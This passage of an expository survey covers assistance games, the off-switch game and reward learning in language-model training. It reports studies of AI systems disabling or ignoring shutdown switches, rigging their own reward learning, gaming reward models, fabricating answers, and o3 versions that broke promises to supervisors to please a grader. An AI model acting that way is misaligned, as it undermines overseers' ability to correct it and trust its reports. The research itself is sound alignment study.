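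The game corrects two flaws in a simpler plan, in which the robot infers a person's reward function from her behaviour and adopts it. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning would learn to want coffee for itself, when it should want her to have coffee. Second, inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. Someone making coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where the spare beans are or what to do when someone leaves the pot on the hotplate.

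Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the second flaw with a person and a robot who make paperclips and staples. The person makes two items, in any mix. The robot watches, and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. The robot doesn't know these values, but it knows that they add up to 1.

| She makes | Worth to her | The robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
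|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

A person who values staples slightly more than paperclips would make two staples if she were working alone, but the robot would then conclude that she clearly prefers staples. She does better to give up 0.02 and make one of each, because only someone who values the two almost equally would do that. Anyone who values paperclips at between about 0.45 and 0.55 does better to do the same. If all values are equally likely, her choice gives the robot 1 bit of information about her values when she acts as if alone and about 1.39 bits when she acts with the robot in mind. The average total value rises only from 69.0 to 69.3, since few people fall in that range.

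In a navigation task with two places of high reward, an expert working alone went to the better one, and the robot learned little except where that place was. The researchers' algorithm then designed a demonstration for teaching, which passed through both places, and the robot's estimate of the reward improved.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of strategies amounts to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which some of what matters is hidden and the agent has to act on probabilities. The robot only needs to remember its current probabilities over $\theta$. This makes the problem much easier than a general game between two players with private information, but exact methods still work only for small cases. The solution also assumes that the players agreed on their strategies beforehand.

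### Asking when the answer matters

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (NeurIPS 2020) compares this approach with learning a reward and then optimising it. Alice's robot at the edge of the lava illustrates the difference. The shortcut crosses two cells of lava, the dirt route lowers the total reward by 0.6, and the robot gives equal probability to three values for a cell of lava. In this version, the robot can also ask Alice.

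| Value of a lava cell | Without asking | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Crosses: −1.0 | Takes the dirt: −0.6 |
| 0 | Crosses: 0 | Crosses: 0 |
| +0.5 | Crosses: +1.0 | Crosses: +1.0 |
| Average | 0 | 0.13 |

The answer is worth 0.13 to a robot that maximises the average, so it should ask when the question's burden on Alice is smaller than that. A robot that finished learning before it set out would have no chance to ask.

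The example also shows that an answer's value can differ from the amount of information in it. Finding out which of the three values is right gives the robot 1.58 bits. Finding out only whether lava is bad gives it 0.92 bits but is worth as much, because the robot crosses if lava is either neutral or good. If the robot already knew that lava was not bad, asking whether it was neutral or good would yield a full bit but be worth nothing on this map. A robot that learns first and acts later cannot tell which answers it will need, so it has to fall back on measures such as mutual information.

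### The off-switch game

A person can always respond to a robot by switching it off. To an agent with a fixed objective, this is just an obstacle, since a robot meant to fetch coffee cannot do so when it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

The robot is considering an action. It can act at once, bypassing the switch, or it can switch itself off, or it can defer by announcing its plan and letting the person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and being off is worth 0.

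| Robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to someone who never errs | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to someone who errs with probability $e$ | $10(1-e)$ | $-10e$ | $6-10e$ |

Deferring to someone who knows the action's worth is the best choice by a margin of 4, because she stops the robot exactly when the action would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

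If she makes a mistake with probability $e$, deferring is better than acting only when $6 - 10e$ exceeds 2, so $e$ must be below 0.4, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the robot defers whenever the person is less likely to be wrong than it is, whatever its level of confidence. At 99% confidence, it defers only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time, and at complete certainty, only to someone who never errs.

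This is sometimes the right result. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Waiting also helps only if the use of the switch reflects what the person knows. If lightning turned the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth 1, less than the 2 from acting.

People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who does. With one setting of their formula, she errs 27% of the time when the action is worth ±10 and 48% of the time when it is worth ±1. A robot that is 60% sure the action is good would defer to her when the stakes are ±10 but act without asking when they are ±1. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs the robot has and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on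 five statistics.

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant to the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and proves that a robot can then have an incentive to disable its switch even if the person is perfectly rational. Suppose the robot has read a log that the person cannot see and is now 90% sure that the action is good. The person has only a clue that is right 80% of the time, and she follows it. Deferring is worth 7 on average and acting is worth 8. Disabling the switch would therefore serve her better, but only if the robot has read the log correctly.

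### Certain and wrong

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* identifies three assumptions behind the result: the game happens once, the person is rational, and giving feedback carries no penalty. Small changes to any of them can stop a robot from deferring. If each interruption reduces the reward by 5, deferring is worth 1 and acting is worth 2, so the robot acts. If the game repeats, the robot learns from her feedback. Suppose she errs 10% of the time and approves the action once. The robot's confidence that the action is good rises from 60% to 93%. Its chance of error is then 7%, lower than hers, so it stops asking.

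If the robot's probabilities are right, she loses nothing by this. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers the case where they are wrong. His robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is therefore worth 2 or −50. But in one case out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever $\theta$ is, and no order from the person can change its choice.

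In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and the true value is −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, so the person would be better off without the robot. A shutdown command doesn't help, because the robot weighs it in the same way and ignores it.

Carey then tried several repairs:

- Engineers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown command. The person can now order the safe action and switch off any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can reach its goal by a path where the command does not work, it takes that path and the losses return.
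- They give the robot a large reward for being off. A healthy robot then switches itself off too, and the person gets nothing from either.
- They pay the robot, when it shuts down, whatever it expected to earn by carrying on. This works if avoiding the switch costs the robot a little, but fails if avoiding the switch earns it a little.

One reply is that the robot should have doubted its formula. Suppose the faulty robot gave a 10% probability to the sign being wrong. Carey assumes that the person gives a random order at most 1% of the time. A single order to take the safe action would then make the robot about 91% sure that the risky action was worth −50, and it would obey. So a modest doubt is enough if it covers the mistake the programmer made. Carey objects that nobody can list every possible mistake in advance, and that reasoning over all of them is intractable. Because an off switch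 is supposed to work when everything else has failed, he would rather it depend on a small, verified component than on all the robot's beliefs being right.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* describes an agent with five separate objectives, in order of priority: deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. They are weighted so that no gain on the task can make up for a loss of deference. The agent defers because its designers ranked deference first, so it would keep deferring even once it was certain about the task. The designers must still define deference correctly in advance, but that is a smaller job than getting every preference right.

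### Steering the lesson

If an agent learns its reward function and maximises it at the same time, it may gain by learning the wrong thing. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) use the example of a child choosing between two careers. The child adopts whichever career a parent recommends, and gets a reward of 10 as a banker or 1 as a doctor. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child asks the mother. The child would still ask her if doing so lost it a point under both reward functions, since 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable.

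In a small grid world, an agent could walk to either parent to ask which career to pursue, or to some money or a stethoscope. Each step reduced its reward by 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent asked neither. Until it asked, its learning rule split the reward evenly between the two careers, so it went for the money and valued this at 4.9. Under the doctor reward function, going for the money was worth −0.1. In another version, each parent was equally likely to give either answer, and the mother's answer was treated as correct. The agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected a reward of 5.2 but got 2.45.

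The child treats a parent's answer as the definition of the right career, just as the literal reading treats a written reward as the definition of what the designer wants. In an assistance game, the answer is only evidence about the person's $\theta$, which is fixed before the game starts. The robot can discover $\theta$ but not change it. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning uninfluenceable and compare it to Bayesian updating. A Bayesian robot cannot expect a question to push its beliefs in a chosen direction. In the off-switch game with a person who never errs, the robot starts with 60% confidence. Her decision raises that to 100% with probability 0.6 and lowers it to 0% with probability 0.4, so the average is still 60%.

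Keeping the average fixed is not enough. In another of their examples, a coin decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent earns a reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards so that it is rewarded when its own side loses. The swap leaves each reward function equally likely, but the agent makes it because losing on purpose is easy.

When an agent can influence the process by which it learns its reward, Armstrong and colleagues propose having it maximise the reward it would have learned under some fixed default behaviour. They compare this to telling a machine to pursue the goal that people would have written in an envelope if they had never turned it on. The machine can still write its own note, but it learns nothing from that note. In the grid world, the default was to walk to the mother. An agent following this rule went to her when it needed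 her answer and earned 5.0 instead of 2.45.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process which people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable", so designers have to define many things rigorously beforehand, including what counts as asking and what counts as a parent. In an assistance game, designers have to be similarly rigorous in modeling how a person's answers depend on what she wants. If the robot has that model wrong, it can come to prefer the answers that are easy for it to satisfy.

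### People who are still finding out

The reply from assistance games depends on there being a $\theta$ to discover, but people do not have a finished reward function. They have partial preferences that make sense in familiar situations, and they work out the rest when something prompts them. Someone asked what she really wants may say money, and confirm it when asked again. A robot that assumes she knows her true reward would consider the question settled, while one that treats her answer as a rough summary would ask whether she would still want the money if she could not spend it, or if everyone despised her for it.

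*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) deals with part of this problem. A person and a robot repeatedly choose among several actions with unknown average rewards. The person suggests an action, the robot takes that action or a different one, and the person then sees how good it was. She learns what she likes only by trying things, as people do with unfamiliar foods.

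Suppose a familiar dish is worth 5 to her each day, and durian is equally likely to be worth 12 or 0. She plays safe on the first day and orders the familiar dish. A robot that assumes she knows her own tastes concludes that she prefers it and serves it for ten days, for a total of 50. A robot that knows she is still learning serves durian once, then whichever dish she prefers. Its ten days are worth 120 if she loves durian and 45 if she doesn't, an average of 82.5.

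Chan and colleagues prove that the first kind of robot can do badly even in the long run, because it can prevent the person from ever learning what she likes. They also prove that if she most often suggests the action that has been best so far, the robot can try other actions on her behalf, less and less often, and the two will eventually settle on the best one.

This is a partial answer, because the dish already has a fixed value and one taste reveals it. Someone deciding what kind of city to live in may form her preference while deciding. In that case she has no earlier preference for her answer to reveal, and the guarantee against steering no longer holds, because a robot that chooses which questions to ask also helps shape the answers.

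Lawrence Chan reviewed the paper seven years later in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*. He still thought the central idea was right, but he worried that the setting was too simple to be interesting and said it was not obvious how to build the idea into practical algorithms. The robot has to keep probabilities over the person's own probabilities. Chan would also have liked to see even a toy application with data from real people.

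### Reading a signal differently

A robot in an assistance game can learn more from each of a person's actions if it assumes that the person chose the action to inform it. Hadfield-Menell's warning about brittle codes applies here too, because a robot that expects a code will infer things the person did not mean if the person is not using one.

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the assumption with a block-building task. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes. The next block has to go at the side to finish the first shape, but it can go at the side or on top to finish the second. The robot starts out 30% sure that the person wants the first shape, and she puts a block at the side.

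A robot that takes a block at the side literally reasons that everyone who wants the first shape would put it there, and so would half of those who want the second. Its confidence in the first shape rises only to 46%, so it builds the second. It would also have built the second if she had put the block on top. If such a robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, she has no move that will correct it. A robot that expects to be taught reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top to make this clear, so it takes a block at the side to mean the first shape.

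| Robot's reading | Person who teaches | Person who just builds |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 70% right | 70% right |
| Expects teaching | 100% right | 65% right |

These percentages assume the 30% starting point is accurate. Misreading someone who just builds loses 5 points, and reading a teacher correctly gains 30. Lazarski and Fisac instead emphasise that the second robot responds to her. She can get either shape once she learns how it interprets her moves, but someone who wants the first shape has no way to get it from the literal robot. Lazarski and Fisac prove that a robot that reasons like the second one can identify the goal in a single step, in a class of games where each goal has its own distinguishing action. In other games, especially where the first mistake is irreversible, she may not have time to learn how the robot interprets her moves.

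### From a handful of goals to 10⁴⁰⁰

For years, researchers studied assistance games with about ten possible goals in small grids. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied house-building in Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. If these were all equally likely, identifying one would take at least 1,329 bits. The person can see a plan of the house, but the assistant cannot. Both receive +1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

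A standard reinforcement learning algorithm did badly. It learned early on that placing blocks usually lost points, so the assistant did almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers noted that this could be dangerous because the assistant might then gain by keeping the person from building. Their method separates predicting from acting. One neural network estimates what the house will look like and what the person will do next, and a search procedure adapted from AlphaZero uses those estimates to plan.

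| Assistant | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | none |
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 179 | 26.0% |

These tests used simulated builders, but the researchers also tried the assistants with real people. Participants rated the game-trained assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the game-trained assistant than alone. When that assistant built the walls too high and someone removed one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. Nobody had trained it specifically to treat a removed block as a correction.

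Much of the success depended on the simulated person used in training. Simulated people who only maximised their reward built far faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. The most useful model combined imitation of five recorded players with some planning. The participants had a finished blueprint in front of them, so the study tests how well an assistant can infer a definite goal, but not how it copes with someone who has not decided what to build.

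*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that the two players repeat many times. But Chan concluded in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that assistance games never gained much traction because they were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings. By 2022 the usual practice was to train a reward model on human preferences and optimise a neural network against it, with no person acting alongside the AI.

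Language models may make the approach easier to apply, because they can list plausible goals and simulate a person's replies. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that uses a language model to do both without further training. The model proposes several guesses about what a user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions. Like Alice's robot at the edge of the lava, it asks a question only if acting after the answer, minus a penalty for asking, is worth more than acting now.

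Researchers tested REVOIR on household cooking tasks in which each user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. With example users to learn from, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences and 59% of the example users'. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, users could correct an answer after seeing it. REVOIR then asked less and relied on the corrections, and it was the only method to need fewer clarifications in total. Reasoning models without REVOIR's calculation generally asked for fewer clarifications when given more reasoning effort.

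REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and in the cooking tasks it had to ask all its questions before starting work. The users in both tests were also language models, which answered according to a goal the researchers had written for them.

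## What reward conveys in the training of language models

Most developers of language models optimise them against a reward model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rather than training them in assistance games. In the simplest version of RLHF, people finish judging answers before this optimisation starts.

### Fitting a reward model and optimising against it

A language model is a policy. Its state is the prompt plus the text it has written so far, and its action is the next word or part of a word. Most of the theory, however, treats a complete answer as a single action.

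People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model is usually another language model, altered so that it outputs one number for each answer. Training adjusts it until its numbers make the recorded choices likely under the formula

$$P(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

where $r(a)$ is the score of answer $a$. This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options with $\beta = 1$. If the model scores one answer 0.8 higher than another, it predicts that a person will prefer that answer 69% of the time. If she does, training moves the scores slightly further apart, with a push proportional to the remaining 31%. If she prefers the other answer, the push goes the other way and is proportional to 69%.

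The trained reward model can score any answer to any prompt, and developers optimise against the scores in two main ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the developers keep the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores a batch of answers, an algorithm adjusts the language model to make the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats with new answers.

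The fitting step is close to the evidential reading, because it treats each choice as evidence that may contain a mistake. The optimisation step returns to the literal reading, treating a score of 3 the same whether people compared thousands of similar answers or none. Gaps are also harder to find in a learned reward function. Alice could have read her list of terrains and noticed that lava was missing, but nobody can check a reward model's parameters that way. Some researchers train several reward models and distrust answers on which the models' scores differ. However, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that reward models that share their early training tend to make the same errors.

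### Overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), researchers at OpenAI, measured what happens when language models are optimised for ever higher scores from a reward model. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, optimised language models against the proxies, and tracked the gold model's scores.

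The gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues plotted it against $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, and the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which is the best of about 1,400 answers. At $d = 5$ it is back to zero, so all the optimisation has achieved nothing. For reinforcement learning, the curve was $d\,(a - b\log d)$, which falls more slowly. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then found that it still held at 60,000, which is a better test than fitting a curve after the fact.

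Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model five times as large did not overoptimise more, but the researchers tried only two sizes.

Gao and colleagues discuss several possible causes of the fall in the gold score, including noise. If the proxy score is the gold score plus random error, optimisation partly selects for the error. When the gold score and the error vary equally, the gold score rises half as fast as the proxy score. It still keeps rising, so noise of this simple kind cannot explain the fall. They think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike those in the comparisons. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model learns that length is good, and optimisation then produces answers far longer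 than any that were compared. The compared answers correspond to the development environment in the lava example, and the very long answers correspond to the lava.

The gold model made the experiment affordable, but it left out another source of error, which is that people's choices may not match what they want, for instance when an answer only looks right to them.

Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. *Direct alignment* methods train the language model directly on the preference comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve used to describe overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods, with another language model judging the answers.

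### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from the model it started as:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x)]-c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $x$ is an answer and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why this form makes sense. Consider the distribution

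$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/c}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing out the KL divergence turns the objective into $c\log Z - c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is a constant, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$ itself. (*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short version of this proof.) It is the same formula as for the agent with limited optimisation that Marklund and colleagues studied, with $1/c$ as the optimisation pressure.

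Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt, and the reward model badly overrates one of them, a piece of nonsense.

| Answer | Starting model | Score | Strong penalty ($c=1$) | Weaker penalty ($c=0.5$) | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 50% | 0 | 25% | 2% | 0% |
| Good | 49.9% | 1 | 68% | 14% | 0% |
| Nonsense | 0.1% | 5 | 7% | 84% | 100% |

With no penalty, training puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward function. For example, a model trained to write good poems would end up writing the same poem every time.

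They interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. This differs from the evidential reading because the candidates are answers, whereas in inverse reward design they are possible true rewards. Each score counts at face value, including the mistaken 5.

The penalty still achieves part of what inverse reward design does. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model compared answers written by language models like the starting model, so the reward model has little basis for scoring answers that the starting model would almost never write. The penalty discourages those answers, but crudely, since some rare answers are excellent.

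Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance from the starting model, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. In their experiment, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this could depend on the training settings.

A penalty on KL divergence from the starting model can also fail outright if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the starting model writes an answer with a mistaken score of 1,000 once in a million times, and one with a mistaken score of a million once in a trillion times. Raising the first answer's frequency to one in a hundred adds 10 to the average score and 0.08 to the KL divergence. Raising the second's to one in 100,000 also adds 10 to the average score, but adds only about a 500th as much divergence.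 With still larger errors, the same gain can take even less divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that in such cases some policies reach any proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model, and are no better than it by the true reward. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the penalty instead makes the true reward rise without limit.

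Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two public reward models and found little sign of them. They also searched for text with an extreme score. If 1% of answers had used the highest-scoring text they found, the average score would have risen by only 0.026, with a KL divergence of 13.35. These results are reassuring about those two models, although the assumption that errors are unrelated to quality probably fails in practice.

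How far it is worth optimising depends on how many comparisons there are. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simple model, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. If $p$ is 1%, the data limit is $3.9\sigma$ for 100,000 comparisons and only $4.5\sigma$ for a million. The formula also gives a rule for the budget, which should grow in line with $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes data and a larger one invites overoptimisation.

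In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the best achievable gold score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. For their smallest reward model, growth as $\log M$ fitted almost as well. The theory also assumes, like Marklund and colleagues' first theorem, that a comparison gives the designer no information about answers outside it, but the researchers tested their reward models on new prompts. Their results are therefore better evidence for the curve than for this explanation of it.

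### Equally accurate reward models, opposite habits

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues studied what makes up the unearned part of a proxy score. They trained small language models from two families, Qwen and Llama, against reward models built from the same families. All the reward models learned from the same pool of comparisons, but the researchers gave the Qwen reward model fewer comparisons than the Llama one so that both predicted 79.8% of held-out choices correctly. Two larger reward models served as the gold standard.

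With a typical KL penalty, the gold score levelled off instead of falling. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. The researchers then asked each model factual questions, as well as questions about 300 things that do not exist, such as invented laws and novels.

| Language model | Reward model | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
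|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | before this training | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | before this training | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model checked facts. The Qwen one gave higher scores to confident detail, and the Llama one to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look the answer up. So the language models learned either to make things up or to stop answering. The reward models' accuracy on comparisons gave no reason to prefer one over the other. Alice had the same problem with reward functions that agreed on every map she tested.

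All the models also often agreed with a wrong answer that the user suggested. Training left this habit roughly unchanged because the reward models scored such answers about the same as answers that resisted the suggestion. The gold models scored the agreeing answers much lower. These were small models, with one to two billion parameters, and the gold standard was again a pair of reward models, though separate language model judges mostly agreed with it.

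### Reward as reinforcement

Both the literal and the evidential reading assume that a reward function describes what somebody wants, accurately or not. Alex Turner, who had written his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, rejected that assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). His argument concerns policy-gradient methods, the kind that developers commonly use on language models. These adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

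$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the answer the model gave. The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the change in parameters that makes that answer more likely, and the reward multiplies it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper about training on random rewards, derives the same formula. An answer with a reward of 1 gets the full push, and an answer with a reward of 0 gets none. The network does not need to receive the reward as an input or represent it anywhere. It simply ends up with different parameters.

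Turner concluded that trained agents will probably not care mainly about reward, and that because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, designers should not think of it as a statement of how good outcomes are.

In Turner's main example, a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations active at the time, which are the ones that recognise and grasp rubbish. Later the robot learns that the button causes the reward. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because its decisions have never depended on the button, and a clever robot would realise that pressing the button would change it so that it no longer tidied up.

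Turner also argued that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that aim at reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people do not generally aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red things. Some theorems guarantee an optimal policy, but they require the agent to try every action in every situation, and Turner pointed out that a real robot that did this would soon destroy itself.

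Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, replied that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters, should therefore favour reward-seeking over time. He thought an agent would learn to want task completion instead only if reward matched it perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden added that small mismatches matter if they are everywhere, because an agent that works out what its human rater will like can then get slightly more reward on almost every task.

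Steve Byrnes defended the narrower claim that "the agent won't necessarily try to maximize reward". Early in training, reward and task completion nearly coincide, so the agent may come to want either or both. An agent that already wants to finish tasks and understands its situation might avoid experiences that would change that goal. Other features of training can favour a policy that earns slightly less reward. Some readers thought the point was familiar from earlier research on learned goals. Turner replied that many people who said so still reasoned as if trained agents would maximise reward.

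The narrower claim is hard to dispute. Christiano and Turner mainly disagree about how often the grader rewards something other than the intended task and whether the model thinks about its grader at all, both of which researchers can investigate. The second question matters because training can only strengthen a computation that occurs. Language models have read a great deal about graders and reinforcement learning before this training begins. Turner wrote that starting from such a model changes the initial computations in a way he had not yet tried to analyse.

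### Testing what a model does when its grader disagrees

A model that tries to do what its developers intend and a model that tries to please its grader behave identically whenever the grader prefers what the developers intend. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, devised a way to tell them apart. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and in the other copy's documents the preferences are swapped. If the copies then write different code, the difference shows whose preference the model follows. The researchers change the model's beliefs through training because a model that reads about a grader's preference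 in its prompt may realise it is being tested.

To check the method, they trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target each time.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the models followed the grader more as training went on, while their response to other authorities changed little. In another test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

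| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. So when the grader rewarded finishing, the late version had learned from the documents that its developers wanted honesty, and it usually broke the promise anyway. This is an extreme form of the literal reading, in which the grader's judgement overrides direct information about what the developers want.

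The average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after Højmark and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to hack its rewards. They also cite research in which training on open reward hacking increased misbehaviour on unrelated prompts.

These results count against Turner's forecast for at least some heavily trained language models, and they roughly match what Christiano expected. They do not contradict Turner's account of the mechanism, because the preference for the grader built up gradually over the run, as it would if reward were strengthening thoughts about graders. Many of the late version's transcripts state such thoughts openly. But the measure does not show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and it covers mainly coding tasks. The versions tested also lacked the safety training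 that a released model would have.

### The same answers under different instructions

If reward strengthens whatever produced an answer, then what the model was responding to should matter. Inoculation prompting relies on this. When developers know that their training examples contain bad behaviour, they add an instruction requesting that behaviour to each training prompt, then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

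Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on programming solutions that passed the one visible test by writing its answer into the code. With ordinary prompts, the model learned to cheat. When the prompts asked for code that worked only on the visible test and failed on everything else, training on the same solutions led it to cheat less and solve more problems correctly. With two of the four instructions, the model did better than it had before this training, even though every training example was a cheat. Unrelated instructions worked much worse.

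The researchers found similar effects in other settings. One model was trained on examples in which reviews that mentioned a restaurant's ambiance always had high ratings. Telling it during training to rate such reviews higher largely stopped it from relying on the pattern afterwards. A model trained on rude Reddit replies was less rude in use if it had been told to be rude during training.

These experiments trained the models to imitate fixed answers instead of using reinforcement learning. This is equivalent to the policy-gradient update with a reward of 1 for every answer, except that the model did not write the answers itself. Wichers and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning version, which they left to future research. In that version, the model answers the ordinary prompt, and training then pairs its answer with the altered prompt.

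The evidential reading offers a natural explanation. Suppose a teacher approves of cheating either in general or only when she has asked for it. If she approves of a cheat she did not ask for, she must approve of cheating in general. If she approves of one she did ask for, both possibilities fit equally well, so her approval is no evidence about whether she wants cheating in general. The instruction supplies the context in which somebody gave approval, as a record of the test maps does for Alice's reward function.

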